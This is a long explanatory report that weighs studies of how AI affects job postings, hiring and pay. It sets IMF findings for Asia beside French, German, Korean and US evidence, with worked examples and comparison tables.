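Companies may not yet be using what the newest models can do. On this view, the decline has only paused and should resume as AI spreads, first at the companies and in the countries that adopt it earliest.

Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two thirds of firms in a Texas survey used AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years before. (The earlier figure of 12 percent for large US businesses evidently reflects a narrower question.) If Asian firms adopted AI at a similar rate, slow adoption would explain a gap that widens gradually, but would not so easily explain one that widens and then stops.

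This explanation works better if firms adopt AI in waves. A firm counts as a user once its staff draft e-mails with a chatbot, but to hand a multi-step process to an AI agent, it must connect the agent to its own data, set limits on what the agent may do and find someone to answer for its mistakes. Hiring could have fallen as chatbots spread in 2024 and 2025, paused, and then begun to fall again once firms put agents to work. This is plausible, but the data can't test it because the Asian data would end just at the pause.

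### A technology boom in the same months

Asia's economy was also doing well when the gap leveled off. According to Gehrke (2026), in *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific*, the region's economy grew by 5.0 percent in 2025, and from mid-year global demand for AI chips, servers and data centers lifted exports and investment. Growing companies have less reason to cut recruitment, so AI's effect on hiring could be larger than it looks.

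The IMF's method removes any growth in hiring that all occupations in an industry share. The boom could therefore hide further substitution only if it raised postings for exposed occupations more than for others in the same industry. For example, a booming chip maker might advertise for many more engineers but only a few more cleaners. If AI had widened the gap to 15 percent and the boom had raised exposed postings by 6 percent relative to the others, the measured gap would be about 10 percent (0.85 × 1.06 ≈ 0.90).

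Higher energy prices could also have made the gap look stable, by holding down postings for less exposed occupations. A factory that cuts production because fuel is expensive may advertise for fewer machine operators while its accounts department recruits as usual. Gehrke dates the shock to February 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East escalated, so this effect would appear only in the last few months of the data.

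Because the boom was so uneven, the cyclical explanation is easier to test than the others. If it is right, the gap should have stopped widening in economies that export a lot of technology, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and kept widening in those affected mainly by higher energy prices. It should also widen when the boom ends. Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026) lists doubts about how long the boom will last among the IMF's main concerns for the region, and in one of the IMF's scenarios, the effects on jobs appear together in the next recession.

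The flat line up to April 2026 is not enough to support Srinivasan's conclusion that AI is mostly reshaping work. Growing demand for people who use AI, a single round of cuts, a pause between waves of adoption, or a boom that supported hiring would each have produced much the same line. These explanations differ mainly in what should happen after April.

### A growing decline in France, Germany and Sweden

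European data that run five months longer do not show a halt. In November 2026 the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs (OEM) published AI-LERT, an indicator of job vacancies in occupations exposed to AI. Gibson (2026) reports its results in *AI and employment*, an article for the technology news site IT-Online.

Aurélien Duthoit of Coface and Axelle Arquié of the OEM studied vacancies registered with France Travail, the French public employment service. They found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and vacancies before ChatGPT's release. A decline in the more exposed occupations emerged in the third quarter of 2023 and has deepened since. By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since before ChatGPT's release, compared with less exposed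 occupations in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8 and 10.2 percent.

| | IMF | AI-LERT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 19 Asian economies, pooled | France, with Germany and Sweden as checks |
| Source of the French or Asian figures | About 40 million online postings | Vacancies registered with France Travail |
| End of the data | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Exposure | How well AI can imitate the abilities an occupation needs | How much of an occupation's work AI could automate |
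| Comparison | Same country, industry and month | Same sector, relative to the third quarter of 2022 |
| Result | Nearly 10 percent lower in more exposed occupations | 12.4 percent lower for each 10 points of exposure in France |
| Direction | Flat after 2024 and 2025 | Still growing |

The 10 percent and 12.4 percent figures measure different things. The AI-LERT figure is a 12.4 percent drop in vacancies for every 10 additional points of exposure, so the gap between two occupations depends on how much their exposure differs. If the effect compounds, an occupation with 20 more points of exposure would have about 23 percent fewer vacancies (0.876 × 0.876 ≈ 0.77). That fits Gibson's report that vacancies in fields such as accounting, IT, law and human resources are roughly 20 to 35 percent below the level expected from trends in their sectors. The French decline therefore seems to be considerably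 larger than the Asian one and still growing.

The exposure scores may account for some of the difference. Coface describes a method that breaks tasks into elementary actions, scores each action by fixed rules, and projects exposure over successive phases of AI technology. AI-LERT's scores cover 923 occupations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and put more than a quarter of the work in fields such as engineering, finance and law within AI's reach. The ratings behind the IMF's index predate ChatGPT. If newer AI has begun to affect occupations that those ratings place low, AI-LERT could show a growing decline where the IMF's comparison shows one that has stopped deepening. But AI-LERT's scores date from a time when the weakness in office hiring was already visible.

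Registered vacancies for exposed occupations may have fallen without any fall in hiring, because French employers can also recruit professionals through private job sites and networks, and may have done so more since 2022. PwC used online postings collected by Lightcast and found that French hiring demand had changed in much the same way across its four exposure groups. Postings for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell from 5.7 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, but postings for the other groups fell too. Both results could be right if exposed occupations are concentrated in sectors that have grown, because PwC compared totals while AI-LERT compares occupations within sectors.

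Lodefalk and colleagues found that job ads for exposed occupations in Sweden had already begun to fall behind after the central bank raised interest rates in April 2022. A comparison that starts in the third quarter of 2022 would count any continuation of that trend as a change since ChatGPT. Duthoit acknowledges that the findings do not isolate AI's contribution, but he considers the slowdown's timing, growth and spread to new occupations hard to ignore.

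AI-LERT also found that vacancies were 14 percent lower for jobs that ask for less than a year's experience and 16 percent lower for those that ask for more than four years. The differences between levels of experience were not statistically significant, so these findings do not clearly support the idea that employers have kept their experienced staff and only stopped hiring beginners.

Whether any of this contradicts the IMF depends on when the European decline deepened. If it deepened steadily through 2025, employers in France behaved differently from those in Asia, and some difference between the two places, such as the technology boom, must explain why. If most of the deepening came after April 2026, the same thing may have happened in Asia after the IMF's data ended. Gibson gives the quarter in which the French decline began and its latest size, but not how it changed in between.

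## Which AI skills do employers ask for, and do the firms that ask hire more?

Demand for AI skills has grown most in the exposed occupations where hiring weakened. The roughly 6 percent of Asian firms that ask for these skills have increased their demand for workers faster than other firms, including in those occupations. Lee and webindia123 both report this difference but don't give its size.

In Bangkok, Kirti drew a broad conclusion from these results, telling Liu that employers "have started thinking about workers differently". The postings support that, but they are weaker evidence that AI skills lead firms to hire more people.

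### From chatbots to company data

An insurance company could want all three of Kirti's kinds of skill: basic AI literacy, specialist use, and the ability to combine AI with the company's own knowledge. A claims clerk with basic literacy might ask a chatbot to summarize a long medical report, then check the summary against the original.

Specialist use includes prompt engineering, which involves writing and testing instructions for a model. The instruction "Summarize this claim" doesn't specify which facts to include. A prompt engineer would list the facts the summary needs and tell the model to write "not stated" when one is missing. The engineer would then test the instructions on a few hundred old claims and revise them where the summaries were wrong.

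Specialists may also build AI agents. For a simple claim, an agent might look up the policy, compare the repair bill with typical prices and prepare the payment, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. The specialist must decide which claims the agent has to pass to a human.

Many companies have data and knowledge that they have never fully used, Kirti said, according to bangkokbiznews, and people who can connect AI to this material could make those companies more productive. A common technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits a company's documents into short passages and indexes them. When an insurer's employee asks whether a policy covers flood damage to a parked car, the software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the AI model along with the question. The model can then base its answer on the company's policy wording,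 which may not have been in its training data. Someone still has to keep the documents current and keep the system from showing confidential files to the wrong people.

These skills probably have different effects on hiring. An employer can add basic AI literacy to almost any ad without changing the job much, while building agents or retrieval systems can be a job in itself. A rise in demand for "AI skills" could therefore come from many reworded ads or from a smaller number of new positions.

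### How fast is demand growing?

Bangkokbiznews reports that demand for AI skills is twice as high in the most affected occupations, which could mean the current level or the growth since ChatGPT's release. 林 describes a chart from the talk showing that demand for skills changed more in the affected occupations after the release, which suggests that the figure refers to growth.

Comparing growth can give quite a different result from comparing levels. Suppose the share of ads that name an AI skill rises from 1 to 5 percent in exposed occupations and from 1 to 3 percent in the others. The increase is twice as large in exposed occupations, but the final share is only two thirds higher. Growth is more informative here because employers were asking programmers and analysts for some AI skills well before ChatGPT. The figure may also cover more than Asia.

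*Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, an earlier working paper covering mostly rich economies, found that AI-related vacancies were growing quickly but still made up less than 1 percent of online postings. Most were in information technology and professional services, and employers mainly wanted skills in machine learning, which is building software that learns patterns from data.

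PwC reports that postings for "AI specialist jobs", which require advanced skills such as machine learning or prompt engineering, rose by 68.9 percent from 2024 to 2025, compared with 8.6 percent for all jobs. Their share of all postings therefore rose by about 56 percent (1.689 ÷ 1.086 = 1.555). If that share had been 1 percent in 2024, it would still have been under 1.6 percent in 2025.

The share of ads that name an AI skill can rise even if the number of those ads doesn't. If 50 of 1,000 ads for exposed occupations name an AI skill and employers then drop 100 of the other ads, the share rises from 5.0 to 5.6 percent. The terms for AI skills also change. If researchers add "retrieval-augmented generation" to their list of skills only in 2025 and do not search the older ads again, demand for it will appear to begin that year.

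### Using AI or developing it

In *Skills That Pay*, an Asian Development Bank paper, Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI from those who develop it. In Indeed postings from January 2019 to December 2024, they found a sharp increase in demand for AI skills, particularly for using AI tools.

Their definition of use, as 林 summarizes it, covers applying generative AI to everyday tasks, connecting existing models to other software, and working with machine learning libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The programmer who builds the insurer's retrieval system on top of an existing model would probably count as a user, like the claims clerk with a chatbot. The growth in use may therefore include a good deal of technical work.

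The regional average hides differences between economies. In Singapore, demand for AI skills more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to Human Resources Online's *Digital skills in Singapore command a 30% wage premium, new report finds*. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines trails peers in digital skills demand, but gap is narrowing* (2026) reports that the Philippines had the lowest demand of the six economies for digital skills, a wider category that includes AI skills, but that demand there has been rising steadily. Across the six economies, it adds, employers increasingly want digital skills in administrative and other jobs outside technology.

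The Indeed data stop at the end of 2024, when the gap in Asian postings was probably still widening. They show that demand for AI skills was already growing during the decline, but not whether it sped up when the decline leveled off.

### Why 6 percent is too low

Firms that use AI often have no reason to mention it when they recruit. The insurer could train the clerks it already has, buy claims software with AI built in, or pay a contractor to set up its agents. It may also assume that any applicant can use a chatbot, as employers assume office workers can use e-mail. Some companies get scarce skills by buying a smaller company that has them, a practice the IMF's January 2026 note, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, calls "acquire-hire".

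Surveys find far more AI use. In *Most Asia-Pacific firms use AI for tasks without cutting jobs*, Lim (2026) reports that 74 percent of 504 companies in the region had deployed or piloted AI. This probably overstates how many firms depend on AI, because a single small trial counts. Business surveys also often reach larger companies than the typical Asian firm, which may be a family shop. The true share of firms that use AI is likely well above 6 percent but below 74 percent.

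The undercount affects the comparison between firms counted as AI adopters and other firms, because many of the other firms use AI too. For example, suppose AI use raises a firm's annual hiring growth from 4 to 8 percent, and half the firms that never name an AI skill use AI anyway. Hiring would then grow by an average of 6 percent at firms that never name an AI skill and 8 percent at firms that do. Economists would find a difference of 2 points, when the real effect of AI is 4.

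That example assumes that firms advertising for AI skills are typical AI users. They probably aren't, which could push the measured difference in the opposite direction.

### Growing firms advertise for new skills

A firm looks for new skills mainly when it is hiring. Suppose an online retailer raises money from investors and doubles its staff, and a few of the new positions involve AI. Its postings grow quickly and mention AI skills, but the investment caused both. The January note found that young, innovative firms with easier access to finance drive much of the demand for new skills. In its US data, at least, the firms that ask for such skills would probably grow faster anyway.

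The way economists identify adopting firms can add to the problem. Suppose each ad has a 1 percent chance of naming an AI skill, whichever firm posts it. If one such ad makes a firm count as an adopter, a firm with 10 ads has about a 10 percent chance of being counted, and a firm with 100 ads has a 63 percent chance. Firms that expand their recruitment would then be more likely to count as adopters, even if AI had no effect on them.

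Economists can avoid some of this by sorting firms by their ads in an early period, such as 2023, and measuring only later growth. That can introduce the opposite error, since firms that recruited unusually heavily in 2023 would tend to slow down afterwards. Economists can also check whether the adopters were already growing faster before they first asked for AI skills. If they were, the later difference is at least partly a continuation of that trend. It is unclear whether the IMF's economists did either.

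The finding that adopters' demand also grew faster in exposed occupations is more informative than the overall difference. If firms adopted AI mainly to replace programmers and clerks, ads for those occupations should have fallen most at the adopting firms. The faster growth is hard to reconcile with that explanation, unless those firms were also expanding for other reasons and this more than offset the replacement.

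But postings for one occupation can cover different jobs. A software company that hires people to build AI agents will advertise for more programmers, even if it needs fewer for its older products. Experienced workers may also benefit at the expense of beginners, as Hosseini and Lichtinger's US data suggest. A total for all experience levels would not show this.

Webindia123 takes the faster growth as a sign that AI can complement human capabilities. That may well be true of some of these firms, but we would see much the same result if expanding firms had more reason to advertise for AI skills.

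### What employers pay for these skills

Advertised pay also indicates how much employers want a skill. The January note studies "new skills", meaning skills that were uncommon or nonexistent a decade ago, such as using cloud computing platforms or visualizing data. More than half involve information technology, and a growing share of them are linked to AI. Others have little to do with AI, and Georgieva's (2026) summary of the note, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, gives the examples of telecare in health and social media in marketing.

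The table puts the note's figures beside those for digital skills from Adrjan and colleagues.

| Skills named in the ad | Where | Extra advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| At least one new skill | United States and United Kingdom | 3 to 3.4% |
| Four or more new skills | United States | 8.5% |
| Four or more new skills | United Kingdom | Up to 15% |
| Basic digital skills | Six Asia-Pacific economies | About 4% |
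| Intermediate digital skills | Six Asia-Pacific economies | About 11% |
| Advanced digital skills | Six Asia-Pacific economies | About 26% |
| Advanced digital skills | Singapore | 30.1% |

None of these figures measures the pay premium for AI skills alone. However, the January note finds that job ads asking for new AI skills offer higher pay, which suggests that employers value these skills.

The premiums also overstate what a worker could expect to gain from a training course. Adrjan and colleagues compare ads with the same job title and account for the other skills each ad requires, so the premiums can't be explained simply by engineers needing more advanced digital skills than receptionists. But an employer that wants advanced skills may also expect a stronger applicant in ways the ad doesn't mention, or may pay everyone well.

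### Fewer vulnerable jobs where demand for AI skills is high

The January note's findings on employment are less encouraging. For new skills in general, a 1 percentage point rise in their share of local job postings in the United States goes with 1.3 percent higher employment and 2.3 percent higher wages. In Germany, the same rise goes with 0.9 percent higher wages and no significant change in employment.

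The note finds no gain in overall employment from AI skills in US local labor markets. Five years after these skills first appeared, employment in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it is 3.6 percent lower in regions with greater demand for AI skills than in other regions.

This can be true even though Asian firms that ask for AI skills increase their hiring faster. Suppose a region has 1,000 workers in vulnerable occupations, 200 of them at AI-adopting firms. These firms win customers from their competitors and grow by 10 percent, to 220 workers. Their competitors shrink by 7 percent, from 800 workers to 744. The region is left with 964 workers, 3.6 percent fewer, even though every adopter has been hiring. A comparison between firms would show the adopters growing, while a comparison between regions would show the net loss.

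Alternatively, firms that adopt AI may hire more programmers and fewer typists. Their total demand for exposed workers could then rise while employment fell in the occupations where AI can most easily replace people. Distinguishing this from a shift of business between firms would require data on both firms and occupations in the same place.

The regional result also has weaknesses. Regions where many employers want AI skills tend to be technology centers, where high rents may drive back-office work elsewhere regardless of AI. The note was published in January 2026, so it could track five-year effects only for skills that had appeared by early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. At that time, employers wanted people who could build machine learning systems far more than people who could write prompts.

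The 3.6 percent is therefore mostly evidence about an earlier generation of AI. It also measures employment in countries outside Asia, so it can't be added to the October study's fall of nearly 10 percent or used to forecast where that fall will lead. It does suggest that demand for AI skills can grow for years while employment in exposed occupations shrinks.

### Do the new openings make up for the lost ones?

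So far the IMF's economists think not, Lee reports. That judgment nearly follows from the headline figure, which covers all postings for exposed occupations, whether or not they ask for AI skills. When a company advertises for someone to build AI agents, the software that sorts the ads will probably label the job as programming. If so, the total already includes the new openings, and the relative decline would have been larger than 10 percent without them.

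Adopting firms would have to increase their postings sharply to close the gap by themselves. Suppose they posted 150 of every 1,000 ads for exposed occupations at the start, and the total then fell to 900 while less exposed postings held steady. If the adopters now post 165 ads, 10 percent more than before, the other firms must have cut theirs from 850 to 735, or nearly 14 percent. To bring the total back to 1,000, the adopters would have to post 265 ads, 77 percent more than at the start. Even that would not be enough if they grew by taking business from the other firms, which would then post fewer ads.

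The gap could also close if the other firms began to hire like the adopters. Whether they do depends on why the adopters hired more. If AI skills made workers productive enough that the adopters wanted more of them, demand for exposed workers should recover as more firms learn to use AI. But if the adopters were expanding anyway, more job ads that ask for AI skills would not bring a recovery.

Some of the gains may fall outside the exposed occupations. For example, a retailer that grows because its programmers use AI will also need more warehouse staff, and those extra postings would widen the gap in the IMF's relative measure. In China Daily's report, Srinivasan cites employers' demand for AI skills to support his view that AI is mostly reshaping work. To test whether AI eliminates little work, economists would have to count all the jobs that adopting firms add and all those their competitors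 lose.

Even if employers created as many openings as they cut, the new ones would not necessarily go to the people who would have filled the old ones. The January note found that workers with new skills mostly have a university-level education, particularly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, though people from every field of study have some IT skills. Someone looking for clerical work would usually need a lot of training to build a retrieval system, and few workers in Asia change occupation each year.

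## Do other studies find the same?

Most other studies, like the IMF's, find that employers' demand for AI-exposed work has weakened relative to demand for other work. They differ on when the decline began and whether it has stopped, and some find little sign that AI caused it. Several find the largest losses among beginners. The IMF's figure, a fall of nearly 10 percent, combines vacancies at every level of experience, and neither Lee nor 林 mentions separate figures for entry-level jobs.

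### Companies in 41 countries

Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink published the broadest comparison, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, in September 2026. They used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Like the IMF's economists, they used job ads to identify companies that adopt AI, looking for jobs that involve using generative AI. But they mainly compare companies, whereas the IMF study mainly compares occupations.

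Because growing companies are more likely to adopt AI, Chandar and Klein Teeselink looked at the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted it. If a German manufacturer starts using generative AI and gives the same tools to its subsidiary in Malaysia, the head office probably didn't do so because of the subsidiary's hiring plans. Comparing the subsidiary with similar ones whose parents had not adopted AI should therefore come closer to measuring AI's own effect. The method is still imperfect, since a parent company that is doing well may expand everywhere at once.

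Juniors' share of the workforce fell at the affiliates of adopters, mainly because the affiliates added senior staff rather than because they cut junior jobs. For example, if an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires 6 more seniors, the junior share falls from 40 to just under 38 percent, though every junior still has a job. Total employment at these affiliates also appears to have grown modestly.

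To interpret such changes, the researchers split them into two parts. AI can make a whole company more productive, so that it wins customers and needs more workers of every type. It can also change which tasks remain for each type of worker. In simplified form:

Change in jobs for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect × effect of changes in that type's tasks

Suppose an affiliate ends up with 6 percent more seniors and the same number of juniors, and higher productivity alone would have increased both groups by 4 percent. AI's changes to tasks then raised the need for seniors by about 2 percent (1.06 ÷ 1.04) and lowered the need for juniors by about 4 percent (1.00 ÷ 1.04), even though the number of juniors didn't change. But these employment figures would also fit a productivity effect of 2 or 6 percent, so the split between productivity and task changes depends partly on the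 researchers' model. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their evidence of productivity gains suggestive.

The IMF's comparison within industries removes much of the productivity effect, so AI could have increased total hiring at some companies despite the relative decline in Asia.

The 41-country study qualifies the IMF's result more than it contradicts it. Both find that companies asking for AI skills tend to grow. But senior employment at the affiliates shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, which would be unexpected if AI had simply reduced demand for this kind of work. The estimates suggest that junior employment shifted away from those occupations, though this is less certain.

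### Different results from the same American ads

Several US studies used Lightcast's job postings and reached different conclusions. Liu and colleagues at the World Bank split equally exposed occupations into two halves by how easily AI could replace the workers. After ChatGPT's release, postings for the more replaceable half fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the other half. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third.

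This supports the IMF's finding of a decline and suggests a larger one in the United States. The IMF's figure seems to be the gap at the end of its period, in which case the comparable US figure is 18 percent, not 12. The US decline also started earlier, when the Asian gap was still close to zero. The US data end in June 2025, so they can't show whether the decline later levelled off as it did in Asia.

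The average also covers kinds of work with very different declines. Liu and colleagues found a fall of 40 percent in administrative support and 30 percent in professional services. If Asia is similar, typists there have faced a decline much steeper than 10 percent, while many other workers in exposed occupations have faced a smaller one.

Samuel Dodini and Tucker Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used a method closer to the IMF's, comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas. They measure exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, estimated from how people use Claude. That share is nearly 5 percent for medical records technicians.

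For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, postings were 5 percent lower by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent lower by early 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole United States. Like the AI-LERT results, the 8 percent depends on the choice of 10 points, and so does its apparent close match with the IMF's figure. For occupations 20 points apart, the difference in postings would be about 15 percent.

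Dodini and Smith also estimated that exposure to AI reduced total online postings in Texas by about 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. A total loss can't be calculated from the IMF's figure, which is relative. The loss in Texas is small because AI can automate few of the tasks in most occupations. If 10 points of exposure is associated with 8 percent fewer postings, a total loss of 2.6 percent corresponds to an average exposure of about 3 points.

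They then followed firms that were in the data throughout the period. Firms that had recruited more for exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. The decline therefore doesn't come mainly from new companies that need fewer people, or from companies closing. The decline also seems to have slowed, which resembles the Asian pattern, although the Texas decline began about a year earlier and had not clearly stopped.

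Liberty Street Economics used postings from the same supplier and a similar exposure measure but found little sign of a distinct AI effect. Its researchers compared occupations that score at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 exposure scale with all others between 2018 and 2025. The gap between the two groups opened before ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023.

The New York researchers treat the flat line as evidence against AI as the cause of the gap, because a technology that gradually displaces workers should keep widening it. The IMF's economists drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar line for Asia, but the line alone isn't enough to support either interpretation.

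An older trend could explain part of the disagreement between the two Federal Reserve banks. Suppose postings for exposed occupations had been falling behind by 3 percent a year since 2021. A study that measures the change from late 2022 to early 2025 would find a decline of about 7 percent, even if ChatGPT made no difference. Dodini and Smith give no figures for the years before ChatGPT's release. On the other hand, the New York results may reflect a slump in technology companies, which the Dallas study removes by making comparisons within industries.

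The New York study is therefore stronger evidence against AI having caused the decline than against the decline itself. It is the best reason to doubt that the American figures confirm the IMF's explanation, but it is weaker evidence about Asia, where the data show no such early decline.

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* found no large effect on the total number of job ads at the company or industry level. According to the note, particular occupations could still have lost postings if companies shifted their recruitment to other work. The finding is compatible with the IMF's result and with a loss as small as the one in Texas, which a study of whole firms could easily miss.

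### Young workers' jobs

Employment records can show who gets a job, including people who never answered an online ad. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data in their US payroll study to June 2026. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 onward.

They found no widespread job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of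 that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the more exposed ones.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Both findings fit the IMF's account of weaker hiring without mass layoffs, and they suggest the effect on beginners can be much larger than a pooled figure indicates.

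The American gap has kept growing, however. It was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026, a period in which the gap in Asian postings was mostly or entirely flat. (Earlier versions of the payroll study gave 13 and 16 percent, but those came from regressions that adjust for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent.)

As in the earlier example of an occupation with 100,000 workers, a single cut in hiring can keep reducing employment for years. In a narrow age group, the decline stops when all the workers in the group have been hired since the cut. Suppose employers hire 1,000 people aged 22 each year for exposed occupations, and all of them stay until they turn 26. At any time, there are 4,000 workers aged 22 to 25. If employers then cut hiring once, to 800 a year, the number of young workers falls by 200 a year for four years, to 3,200, and stays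 20 percent below its old level.

If that is what happened in the United States, the gap should stop growing in about 2027. If it is still widening after that, employers must have kept cutting their hiring of young people. The example also shows that for weaker hiring to cause a 19 percent shortfall, hiring must fall by at least 19 percent, about twice the average decline in Asian postings.

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and the pattern is stronger in this sample than in national surveys. About 30 percent of the records lack a job title, though the results barely change when the researchers fill in missing occupations from a worker's other records. Government data on workers' ages and industries show a similar pattern, so the choice of firms is unlikely to explain the whole result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive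 and don't claim to have measured an effect of AI.

Even a large loss of jobs among beginners hardly affects the whole labor market. Atkinson and Yamco, also of the Dallas Fed, calculated in January 2026 that if every job lost in the young, most exposed group had turned into unemployment, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

German data show the same contrast between beginners and everyone else. An early indicator from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. The institute's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reports that employment of young people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations, while total employment remains stable. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) quotes ifo's president,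 Clemens Fuest, as seeing "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI".

The headline of ifo's press release describes a strong effect on beginners' prospects. A month earlier, Ketheeswaran (2026) gave a more reassuring summary in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, an article for IAB, the research institute of Germany's employment agency. It also reports no general decline in employment and an increasingly negative effect among younger workers, but it describes the effect as small relative to the business cycle. The two accounts differ mostly in what they compare the effect with, since a drop that matters a great deal to a graduate looking for office work can be minor next to a recession.

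German employers rarely give AI as their reason for not hiring beginners. In a survey by ifo and the job platform Stepstone, 29 percent of personnel managers were hiring no beginners, and only 4 percent of those gave AI and automation as the reason, according to ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026). That is about 1 percent of all the managers surveyed. AI's influence is probably larger, because a manager whose team gets more done with AI may answer that there is no need for new staff. The figure also leaves out companies that still hire beginners but fewer than before. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that AI is the main reason German graduates struggle to find work.

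The Bank of Korea found in late 2025 that South Koreans aged 15 to 29 held about 210,000 fewer jobs than three years earlier. Nearly all of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained about as many jobs, most of them also in exposed industries. South Korea's young population is shrinking, so some of the loss would have happened without AI, but that doesn't explain why it was concentrated in exposed industries. A slump in particular industries might explain it. The Bank of Korea's analysis can't rule that out because it groups jobs by industry, while the IMF compares occupations within the same industry. The Korean result makes it plausible that beginners also account for much of the decline in the IMF's data, but doesn't prove it.

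### Are ads for beginners falling faster?

If employers mainly need fewer beginners, ads for junior positions should fall more than ads for senior ones. They did in the World Bank's US data, where Liu and colleagues found a relative decline of 18 percent for positions that don't require an advanced degree and 20 percent for those that don't require extensive experience, compared with 12 percent overall.

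Liberty Street Economics also tested this but found no clear trend from 2018 to 2025 in the gap between junior and senior ads within highly exposed occupations. The research survey *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes another study of online postings, which found a relative decline in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release but no significantly stronger decline for junior vacancies. It also cites work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found either no distinct drop in junior hiring or no higher unemployment since language models arrived. According to Lambert and Schindler, the apparent effect of AI in some data becomes considerably weaker once researchers account for remote work.

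The studies of postings and of payrolls could both be right. A 24-year-old may get a job whose ad asks for two years' experience, and an experienced worker may take a junior job when better ones are scarce. Suppose employers place 100 junior and 100 senior ads in AI-exposed occupations, and young people get 80 of the junior jobs. Employers then cut both kinds of ad to 90, and young people get only 65 of the junior jobs because a larger number of experienced workers now apply for them. The number of young people hired has fallen by 19 percent, but half of all ads are still for junior jobs.

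Junior jobs are also common among online ads in general. In Dodini and Smith's data, fewer than half of firms' typical ads explicitly ask for more than two years' experience. So even an equal fall in junior and senior ads would hit people entering the labor market hard, because they have no current job to stay in. The Texas researchers report that state records already show an effect on recent graduates' employment and earnings. Smith (2026) attributes part of the graduates' difficulties to weaker demand for work that generative AI can do more efficiently, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*.

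Research on specific AI tools finds larger differences between junior and senior workers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies what happened when companies adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes computer code. Before Copilot launched, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into roles that involve a lot of coding. The estimates imply that adopting Copilot reduces this share to 52 percent.

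That change in shares could mean very different losses in coding jobs. If a company still hires 100 junior technical workers, its coding hires fall from 72 to 52, or by 28 percent. If it instead still hires 28 people for the other roles, its coding hires fall from 72 to about 30, or by 58 percent. The companies also placed fewer technical ads, but the ads stayed online as long as before. The researchers conclude that demand fell, because the ads would have stayed up longer if employers had only had more trouble finding suitable people.

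Experiments suggest that beginners gain the most from generative AI on individual tasks, but the Copilot study finds that it leads companies to hire fewer of them, at least for coding roles. This is perhaps because a company with more productive programmers needs fewer people to write the same amount of code.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) is about the newer AI agents, which matter for whether the decline will resume. It combines 34.8 million US postings with usage records for more than 400 AI models. The researchers measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with total weekly use of AI agents. A company one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine. The gap was mainly in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Exposure to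 AI use in general made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for agents.

This fits the idea that the decline in Asia has only paused between waves of adoption. But share prices can move with the use of agents for other reasons, such as changes in how investors view software companies. The researchers checked their measure against what companies said about AI in financial filings and on earnings calls. That makes it more credible, but the sample includes only US-listed companies.

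### Why the results differ

The main results use different measures, so their percentages are not estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Fit with the IMF's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Postings and employment records, 41 countries | Affiliates of AI adopters and similar affiliates | Smaller junior share, mainly because senior jobs grew | Qualifies it |
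| Liu and colleagues | US postings, 2018 to mid-2025 | Occupations above and below median risk of substitution | 6% lower in the first year, 18% by the third | Supports a decline, but a larger one |
| Dodini and Smith | Texas postings, to early 2026 | 10 points more exposure, same industry | About 8% lower by early 2025 | Supports it |
| Liberty Street Economics | US postings, 2018 to 2025 | Exposure of at least 0.2 and below | Decline began before ChatGPT, flat after 2023 | Contradicts AI as the main cause |
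| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Ages 22 to 25, more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall, still growing | Supports it for beginners, but shows no halt |
| ifo Institut | German employment and hiring by age | Young starters in 140 occupations | Falling in exposed occupations, total stable | Supports it for beginners |

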